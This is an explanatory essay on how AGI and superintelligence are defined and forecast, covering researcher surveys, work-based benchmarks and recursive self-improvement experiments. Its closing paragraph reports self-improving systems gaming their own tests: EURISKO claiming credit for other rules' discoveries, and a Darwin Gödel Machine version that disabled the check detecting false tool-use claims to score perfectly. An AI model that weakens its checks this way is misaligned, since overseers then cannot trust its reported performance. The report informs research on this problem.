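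A different group of 774 researchers were asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but the question excludes deployment.

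The forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and full automation a 50 per cent chance by 2116. These dates should be closer together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues calculated the dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so the dates are not medians, though many reports call them that.

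Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the other group had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, people may well give a later date for all occupations.

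In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may have expected at least one person somewhere to keep a job, perhaps because people would bar machines from it. If so, they were forecasting adoption despite the instructions. This is plausible, because "full automation of labor" sounds more like a description of the economy than "machine intelligence" does.

Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the chance that it would arrive within certain periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied 34 years. Both groups were given the same definition, so part of the uncertainty comes from how people estimate probabilities rather than from what AGI means.

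AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates were earlier than in the previous round, but they were still 56 years apart. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the response rate was about 10 per cent. The survey's designers think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences used to find people to invite. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and AI had improved a great deal in that time.

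AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, finds that the earlier date, for tasks, has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations. It combines the answers to both questions into a single date, 2073. That is a reasonable summary if both groups were forecasting the same event, but if they understood the questions differently, 2073 is an average of forecasts for two different events and may not describe either.

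### Other definitions and their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a demanding definition of AGI that requires a machine to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. When the institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

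The forecasting website Metaculus needs questions that an administrator can settle, so it uses lists of tests. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore an old Atari game. The question on the first "general" AI system uses harder tests instead, including a two-hour Turing test, expert-level exam questions, programming problems, and building a complicated model car from its instructions.

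None of these tests is a job, and a system could pass them all without being much use to an employer. Sarma and colleagues consider the bar lower than the one many common definitions set. But Metaculus requires a single system to pass every test, so a collection of a thousand narrow programs wouldn't count as AGI.

| What has to happen | Who made the forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the "weakly general" tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
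| One system passes the "general" tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

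The definitions cannot explain all of these differences. The institute's definition leaves out physical work and cost, so in those respects it is easier to meet than HLMI. Yet the institute's experts gave a later date, even though they answered after another 16 months of rapid progress. The two surveys had different respondents and methods, and the institute's date would be later still without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The comparison within the AI Impacts survey is better evidence of the effect of wording, because that survey randomly assigned similar researchers to the two questions.

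### Testing machines on paid work

Researchers can also test work-based definitions directly, by giving AI systems work that people have been paid to do. OpenAI released one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. These occupations consist mainly of computer work and include software developers, lawyers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a patient's care plan.

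The system receives written instructions and any files it needs, and must produce a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Another professional in the same occupation then compares its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the system's work is judged at least as good. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6 per cent. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

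The Remote Labor Index came out a month after GDPval and gave a very different impression. The data company Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation directed by Dan Hendrycks. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product animations, architectural plans and video games. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system in the first results, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

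Much stronger models have come out since then, so neither test's first result shows what AI can do in late 2026. But there are several reasons why the two tests gave conflicting results for systems from the same period.

GDPval breaks work into separate, specified assignments, for which someone has already decided what the client needs and collected the files. A freelance project usually involves many steps that depend on one another, and a mistake in one can ruin the result. If a project has 20 such steps, a machine that gets each one right 85 per cent of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete only about 4 per cent of its projects (0.85²⁰). People make mistakes too, but they usually notice an error such as a missing wall in a drawing before sending the work to the client.

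GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also test different kinds of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a written document, which is what language models do best. Many of the Remote Labor Index's projects are in design, animation, sound and video, where a system has to operate specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds. A system that scores low on those projects could still be good at accounting.

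*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers a broader range of tasks than either test but sets a lower standard. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and had experienced workers evaluate what AI models produced. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030.

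In that projection, success means work of "minimally sufficient quality", so it would not show that a model outperforms people, which the Charter requires. The sample also includes only tasks that a language model could attempt, so a 70 per cent success rate on them does not mean that a model can do 70 per cent of the economy's work. If the failures are spread across every kind of task, a firm could not hand over seven tasks in ten without someone checking all the results.

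The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the Charter's requirement of autonomy, because it tests complete projects that customers bought. GDPval is a better sample of valuable desk work, because its occupations were chosen partly by the total wages they pay. Neither includes physical work or jobs that last months, so even a perfect score on both would not show that a system meets the Charter's definition.

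### Does work measure intelligence?

The best reason to define AGI by work is that many people care about AI because of what it will do to jobs and incomes. A finance ministry can use a forecast of how much paid work machines will be able to do, but would struggle to use a forecast of their working memory. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. For people making policy, a definition that relates to the decision at hand is more useful than a neater one.

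Jobs also require abilities that a test designer might forget to include, such as a receptionist's tact or a plumber's sense of how hard to turn a wrench. An employer will notice if a machine lacks them.

Work-based definitions cover only some of AI's consequences, though. A system that could break into computer networks might do great harm even if it couldn't do any ordinary job. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology before it counted as AGI under any definition.

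The argument against these definitions is that work depends on much besides intelligence. Cooking dinner takes the same skill at home as in a restaurant, but it is paid work only in the restaurant. If we scored a machine by the wages of the work it replaced, it would get no credit for doing parents' unpaid work. Costs and laws also affect whether machines take over a job, without changing what the machines can do.

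Careful wording can remove some of these influences. The AI Impacts questions are about what is feasible, which excludes law and custom, and the Charter leaves out cost. But we then can't use employment figures to judge whether a machine qualifies, because they show only what employers have adopted. Someone has to give the machine the work and grade the results, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do.

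At that point the definition is much closer to the ability-based ones than it first appears, because both require machines to match people on a list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from psychology and give every ability the same weight, while a work-based test takes its list from the labour market and can weight tasks by what people pay for them. Wages are a sensible weight for predicting economic effects but a poor one for measuring intelligence. If a care worker earns a fifth as much per hour as a programmer, it doesn't follow that care work requires a fifth as much intelligence.

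## How is superintelligence defined?

A superintelligence must be far more capable than people, but definitions differ on which people it must outperform, by how much, and whether speed alone is enough.

### From Good to the Statement on Superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, so one that surpassed everyone at science and law but wrote mediocre poems would not qualify. Good argued that such a machine could design an even better one, but a much weaker definition would have supported this argument, because the machine would only need to surpass people at designing machines.

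The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) extended the idea beyond machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in a person closely linked to a computer, or in a biologically improved brain. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which surpasses human minds in more than speed, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong kind would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. The example is a good reason to think that speed cannot supply an ability that is missing altogether, but it is less informative about a fast human mind, which already has the abilities people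 use to do science.

Nick Bostrom's definition is easier to apply. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. "Practically" allows a few exceptions, so a system that excels elsewhere but writes mediocre poetry might qualify. Bostrom left open how the superintelligence works and whether it is conscious, which avoids the dispute over Searle's Chinese room. It also need not be a machine, since Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) includes a human brain with extra circuitry among the possibilities.

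*Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide, quotes the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the earlier phrase "best human brains". Read literally, "humans" could mean typical humans, which would make the definition far easier to satisfy, though nothing suggests that Bostrom intended this.

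In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define any of these terms in a talk. The published paper does define them, but the definition of AI++ depends on how one measures the gap between human and mouse intelligence.

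Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 scientists and other public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The sentence they signed, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, does not define the term. The statement comes closest to a definition in an introductory paragraph, which describes AI companies' goal as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

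The institute's announcement of the campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a weaker definition, which requires AI to outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, with no minimum margin. A system that was slightly better than everyone at 60 per cent of tasks would be superintelligent according to the announcement but not according to the introductory paragraph. We therefore can't tell from a signature on the Statement whether the signer would want to ban that system.

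| Definition | Whom must it beat? | At what? | By how much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom (2014) | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Chalmers's AI++ (2010) | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as a whole | As far as that person is beyond a mouse |
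| Introduction to the Statement (2025) | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| Announcement of the Statement | "All humans" | Most cognitive tasks | Any margin |

The chess program Stockfish meets none of these definitions because it works in only one domain, and getting better at chess would not change that. A program that also mastered Go and poker would still cover too few domains.

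### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three ways a system could be superintelligent. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour.

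Suppose an emulation of an ordinary engineer runs 1,000 times faster than the engineer's own brain. It would complete a year of uninterrupted thought in 8.76 hours, and a normal working year of about 2,000 hours in about two hours.

| Speed | Time needed for a 2,000-hour working year | Time needed for a full calendar year | How long a one-metre fall seems to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human speed | 2 hours | 8.76 hours | 7.5 minutes |
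| 10,000 times | 12 minutes | 53 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 7 seconds | 32 seconds | 5 days |

The last column is based on a passage from Bostrom's book that *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces. In the passage, a friend drops a teacup, and a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches it fall towards the carpet. Bostrom says the fall would seem to take several hours. From a height of one metre, it would seem to take about an hour and a quarter, which is still long enough to read a scientific paper.

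*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, explains that Bostrom thinks such speeds are possible because electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons. A mind made of them might not think ten million times faster, though, because imitating one step in a neuron may take many steps in a computer.

Chalmers would not call the fast engineer superintelligent. He treats speed and intelligence as separate, so speeding up a mind without otherwise changing it does not make it more intelligent. Bostrom's usage is more helpful for predicting what a system could get done. Chalmers's is closer to ordinary speech, since we don't usually think people would become cleverer if they lived for a thousand years.

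A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, is vastly better than that of any existing system. It can improve by adding members or organising them better. For example, a million copies of a competent AI researcher, lawyer and engineer might divide the design of a new railway, with some surveying routes while others drafted contracts or checked bridges.

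This works best when the parts of a job can proceed at the same time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person thinking ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups can also be slow to react. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American chain Target, an employee may stop the thief, but the company as a whole does no new thinking, since it decided months earlier how to staff the shop and train the employee.

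The third form is quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a system could do mental tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do algebra and other animals cannot. For example, people recognise a friend's face at a glance because the brain has specialised machinery for vision, but they have to study a long computer program line by line. A system with comparable machinery for code might see a flaw in a million lines as easily as people recognise a face.

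The words "in practice" limit the definition to what people can actually do. One could object that quality is only a matter of speed, since a person with enough paper and time could carry out by hand every step of any program, including the one that finds the flaw. But the work might take longer than a lifetime, and the person might not understand it, just as the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese.

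### Whom must a superintelligence beat?

In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Organisations may still be harder to beat than any of their members.

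Suppose System R is far better than the best human in every field. Only one copy is running, but it works around the clock, and an hour of its work is worth ten hours of a leading expert's. We can compare its yearly output with that of a drug company whose 10,000 skilled employees each work 2,000 hours a year.

- System R: 8,760 × 10 = 87,600 expert hours
- The company: 10,000 × 2,000 = 20,000,000 hours

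Even if everyone on the company's staff is as good as the leading experts, System R beats any one of them in any contest. But on work that can be divided among many people, the company does more than 200 times as much as System R.

| Comparator | Does one copy of System R pass? |
|---|---|
| One expert | Yes |
| The best human in each field | Yes |
| A large organisation, on divisible work | No |
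| All of humanity, on divisible work | No |

It might still beat the company at work that depends on a single insight, such as finding a proof, because 10,000 good chemists can't do the work of one great mathematician. So a comparison with an organisation has to specify the kind of work.

It also has to specify how many copies to count. A thousand copies of System R would do 87.6 million expert hours of work a year, more than four times as much as the company, but only as much as about 44,000 leading experts. None of the definitions in the first table above specifies whether to count one copy or as many as the owner can afford. One copy seems right for measuring intelligence, because a second copy has no knowledge that the first lacks, but all the copies count when judging how much power a system would give its owner.

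The phrase "all humans" in the Statement is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean every person taken separately, in which case System R passes easily, or everyone working together, in which case it fails. The first reading is more natural and would put System R under the ban. The second sets a much higher bar, and a ban that applied only above it would leave many dangerous systems legal.

### Is intelligence a quantity?

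Many people doubt that there is a single scale of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top, although talk of machines becoming "more intelligent" suggests one. As Chalmers describes their view, there are many ways to evaluate a mind, and none deserves to be called *the* measure of intelligence. He accepts that the correlations between human abilities need not hold in machines.

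A serious problem for Chalmers's definition of AI++ is that whether a machine qualifies can depend on whether we subtract or divide intelligence scores. The definition requires the machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human scores 100, and a machine scores 199. If we subtract, the machine is 99 points ahead of the human, and the human is 99 points ahead of the mouse, so the machine qualifies. If we divide, the human has 100 times the mouse's score, but the machine has only 1.99 times the human's, so it falls far short. Chalmers knew that rescaling could defeat his argument for an intelligence explosion, and he limited the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions don't help much in deciding whether to subtract or divide.

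Bostrom's definitions avoid most of this difficulty because they can be applied one domain at a time. We can compare a machine with the best mathematicians at mathematics and with the best negotiators at negotiation. If it wins every comparison, we don't have to combine the results into one score or decide which domain counts for more. Chalmers similarly restates his argument in terms of specific "cognitive capacities", such as programming ability, which we can compare between systems without assuming that general intelligence exists.

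We can measure even the size of the lead without a universal unit. In chess, we can count how often the machine beats the world champion. For legal briefs or short stories, expert judges could compare the machine's work with the best human work without knowing which is which, much as they do in GDPval. A machine that won 99 per cent of these comparisons in every domain would be "much" better than people in a fairly clear sense.

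Bostrom's definition still leaves some room for argument because it requires only "practically every" field. If a machine leads in 95 fields out of 100, we have to decide whether the other five are minor exceptions. They might be five styles of poetry, or they might include all of social skill. The result also depends on how we divide up the fields, as it does with the ten CHC abilities. Success in some fields is also not good evidence of success in the rest. Chalmers thinks a measure of intelligence might correlate much more closely with skill at calculation than with wisdom, so it is useful that Bostrom mentions wisdom and social skills separately.

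None of the definitions here requires unlimited intelligence, only intelligence well above the human level. Some critics also object that intelligence cannot increase without limit, and they may well be right. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are already close to those limits.

### Limits from experiment, data and chance

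Thinking better does not always produce an answer. Suppose a medical project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 60 of them thinking and 40 waiting for cells to grow. A mind that is 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about an hour and a half, but the cells would still take 40 days. The project would go only two and a half times as fast, and a mind a million times faster would barely improve on that.

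Lack of data is a different kind of limit. If an ancient script survives in only a few short inscriptions, they may fit many possible translations, and no reader, however intelligent, could tell which is right. With a fair roulette wheel, the best possible forecast of the next number is no better than a random guess.

Scientific progress may also become harder over time. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read or use most of what others discover. Another participant thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and described his own experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first published experiment, researchers put some graphene on a surface and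 attached a few wires. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking graphene and boron nitride in perfectly smooth layers, with wires in exact positions.

The figures come from informal counts of notable discoveries, so they are weak evidence of how fast science has slowed. The reason for the slowdown matters more here. If the main problem is organisation, a superintelligence that could read everything and coordinate its own copies might avoid it. If the easy discoveries have already been made, a superintelligence would face harder problems too, though it might be much better at solving them.

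None of these limits makes superintelligence impossible under Bostrom's definitions, because the system only has to do better than people. It could choose more informative experiments, so that the medical project needed one round of cell growth instead of three, and it could notice patterns in old data that people had missed. Where people can already achieve the best possible result, the system can only tie. For instance, any careful adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, and no machine can do better against another careful player. Good's "all", if read literally, would therefore make an ultraintelligent machine impossible, but Bostrom's "practically every field" allows for such ties.

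## Could an AI system design a more capable successor?

Good defined the ultraintelligent machine in order to argue that it could design an even better one. If he was right, superintelligence could follow human-level AI with little further work from people. Philosophers debated this for decades without much evidence. AI systems now help build AI, so researchers have begun to measure how much these systems contribute.

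### Good's argument

Good needed only a few lines in 1965. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

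He added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by supposing that people build the best machine they can. If that machine is a better designer than they are, it can build a machine better than any that people could have built, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

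This shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They point out that ideas may become harder to find, or that computing power or another necessary input may run short.

### Chalmers's version

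Chalmers's longer version makes it easier to see where people disagree.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

Each premise assumes that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his conclusion does not require a sudden change.

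Premise 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to produce more intelligent ones. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, since parents cannot have cleverer children just by getting better at it. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. They have done both for years, so the premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010, although methods that have worked below the human level may not keep working above it.

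Premise 3 depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers how this could fail if a 10 per cent increase in intelligence led to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, so that the total gain never exceeded about 21 per cent. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Turing could help to invent the computer and an average person could not. But Turing worked on an unsolved problem, and a machine trying to improve a design that many others have already improved may gain much less from the same advantage.

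Critics have attacked different parts of the argument. The philosopher Prinz (2013) replied to Chalmers. More recently, according to elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?*, the computer scientist Peter Bentley dismissed the idea that AI will "magically" start to produce better and better AI by itself.

| Critic | What the critic denies |
|---|---|
| J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose | Premise 1: they argue that no ordinary computer program can reproduce human thought |
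| Searle and Ned Block | That a machine which behaves intelligently must have a mind |
| Someone who thinks people are close to the highest possible intelligence | Premise 2 |
| Bentley | Premise 3: continued improvement also needs better hardware and demanding tests in the real world |
| Prinz | That nothing will intervene: human life may end long before superintelligence arrives |

Searle and Block's objection does not affect the conclusion, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. He replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that both allow the brain to be some kind of mechanism, and people might one day build such a mechanism even if it is not an ordinary computer. In the IEET article, Pigliucci complained that Chalmers's talk gave no reasons for any of its steps. The published paper gives reasons for all of them. Its case for proportionality is the weakest, and evidence from present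 AI systems is most useful there.

### Self-editing programs, successors and faster researchers

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean that a program edits itself, that an AI system trains a successor, or that AI helps human researchers work faster.

A coding agent is a language model that writes software with the help of a harness. When the agent edits itself, it usually rewrites the harness and not the language model, so the model limits how far the agent can improve. To train a successor, a system has to produce a new network, which means preparing data, writing the training code and paying for a training run. Helping researchers requires much less autonomy. An engineer might ask a model to find a bug in the next model's training code, then decide what to do about it.

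All three can create feedback, but improvement alone does not make a process recursive. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that updates itself every day from users' clicks. It gets better at recommending, but not at improving itself. Similarly, an agent that gets better at fixing bugs is not improving recursively unless the changes help it make the next round.

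News reports often skip these distinctions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help. But according to the blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was describing researchers and models working together when he said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

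The formal ideal of a self-editing program is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving mathematically that the change is worth making. The proof rules out harmful changes as long as the machine's assumptions about the world are true. One can imagine proving that a new version of a sorting program always gives the same answers in fewer steps, but nobody knows how to prove that a change to a language model will improve its medical advice. Working systems therefore make a change, test the result and keep it if the score rises, which is practical but only as reliable as the test.

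### How much feedback is enough?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains the speed of improvement with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a team supplies 100 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 20. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives a gain of 5 points a year. If the system becomes good enough to contribute another 100 units itself, the rate doubles to 10 points. But if the easy improvements have run out and recalcitrance has risen to 40, the rate stays at 5.

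Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rises just as quickly. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance helps organise the question, but nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain.

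A simpler model uses one number, *r*, which is how many further doublings each doubling of capability brings about. Suppose that the number of people and the computing power stay fixed and that every round takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 doublings, so capability levels off at four times its starting level.

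| After round | Total doublings if *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 26.0 |

With *r* = 1, capability doubles every round. With *r* = 1.2, each round brings more doublings than the last, and after ten rounds capability is about 65 million times its starting level. No real process could continue like that for long, so *r* would eventually have to fall.

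Progress can still be large when *r* is below 1. The total number of doublings is then 1/(1 − *r*), so an *r* of 0.9 gives ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, before progress stops. Companies also keep adding staff and chips, which can sustain progress even when *r* is low.

The length of each design round matters too. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which AI designers run on the processors they design. If the first design takes two years and each new generation works twice as fast, the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on. At that rate, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years, though the laws of physics would prevent this.

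The model also assumes that we know what it means to double capability, which is as doubtful as a single scale of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the training compute. By one such measure, efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings.

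Their condition for "self-sustaining acceleration" has the same form as the *r* model. They multiply the effects at each step of the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. Growth speeds up without additional people or chips only if the total feedback, including the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold in a different way. It adds that a system may cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be rapid even if the system hasn't crossed it.

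### What could lower *r*?

Ideas may become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Studies of earlier progress in software and AI also suggest that knowing existing algorithms does not, by itself, make it easy enough to find new ones for growth to accelerate. AI researchers could offset this up to a point if they became much better or more numerous.

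Computing power is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments using the rest. Even a thousand AI researchers with good ideas would have to share the same chips to test them. Some algorithms also show their advantage only in very large training runs, so a company might discover them before it could afford to use them.

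Experiments also take time. A month-long training run will not finish sooner because a researcher thinks faster, just as the cells in the medical project would not grow faster. Researchers could skip some of these runs if small experiments predicted the results of large ones.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them ten times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 55, and further improvements to that process could never bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the easy part, then slows until AI can also improve the other. Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed.

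More capable models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for the chips, data and experiments used to develop the next models. This feedback already exists, and it could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not. It is slower than improving software because it requires building power stations and data centres.

### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to suggest changes to a program. It runs and automatically scores each new version, then uses the best ones as starting points for the next round. It made an important piece of the code for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. Gemini thus helped to train its successors, but only slightly, because the improved code was a small part of the training process.

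The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the same month, edits itself. It starts with one coding agent, which examines its own failures and rewrites its code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, saves working versions in an archive, and chooses agents from the archive to modify next. A version with a poor score can stay in the archive, since one of its descendants may do better.

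After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, scores rose less. This suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires. But the language model inside the agent never changed, so the gains came entirely from using the same model more effectively.

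In July 2026, the start-up Weco announced AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports Weco's claim that the improved agent beat a version its engineers had spent two years refining. This is evidence of automated improvement but not yet of recursion, because nobody has shown that the improved agent is better at improving another agent.

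Experiments on training whole models have made less progress. elDiarioAR describes A-Evolve-Training, a method that tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds, it used earlier results to choose what to try next and achieved modest gains.

These programs can also raise their scores by cheating. EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981, gave its rules credit for useful discoveries, and one rule gained credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to reduce false claims about using its tools, but one version got a perfect score by disabling the check that detected them. Weco reduced such cheating, but did not eliminate it, by keeping some tests hidden from the agent. A system that can influence its own test may raise its score by weakening the test, without becoming more capable.

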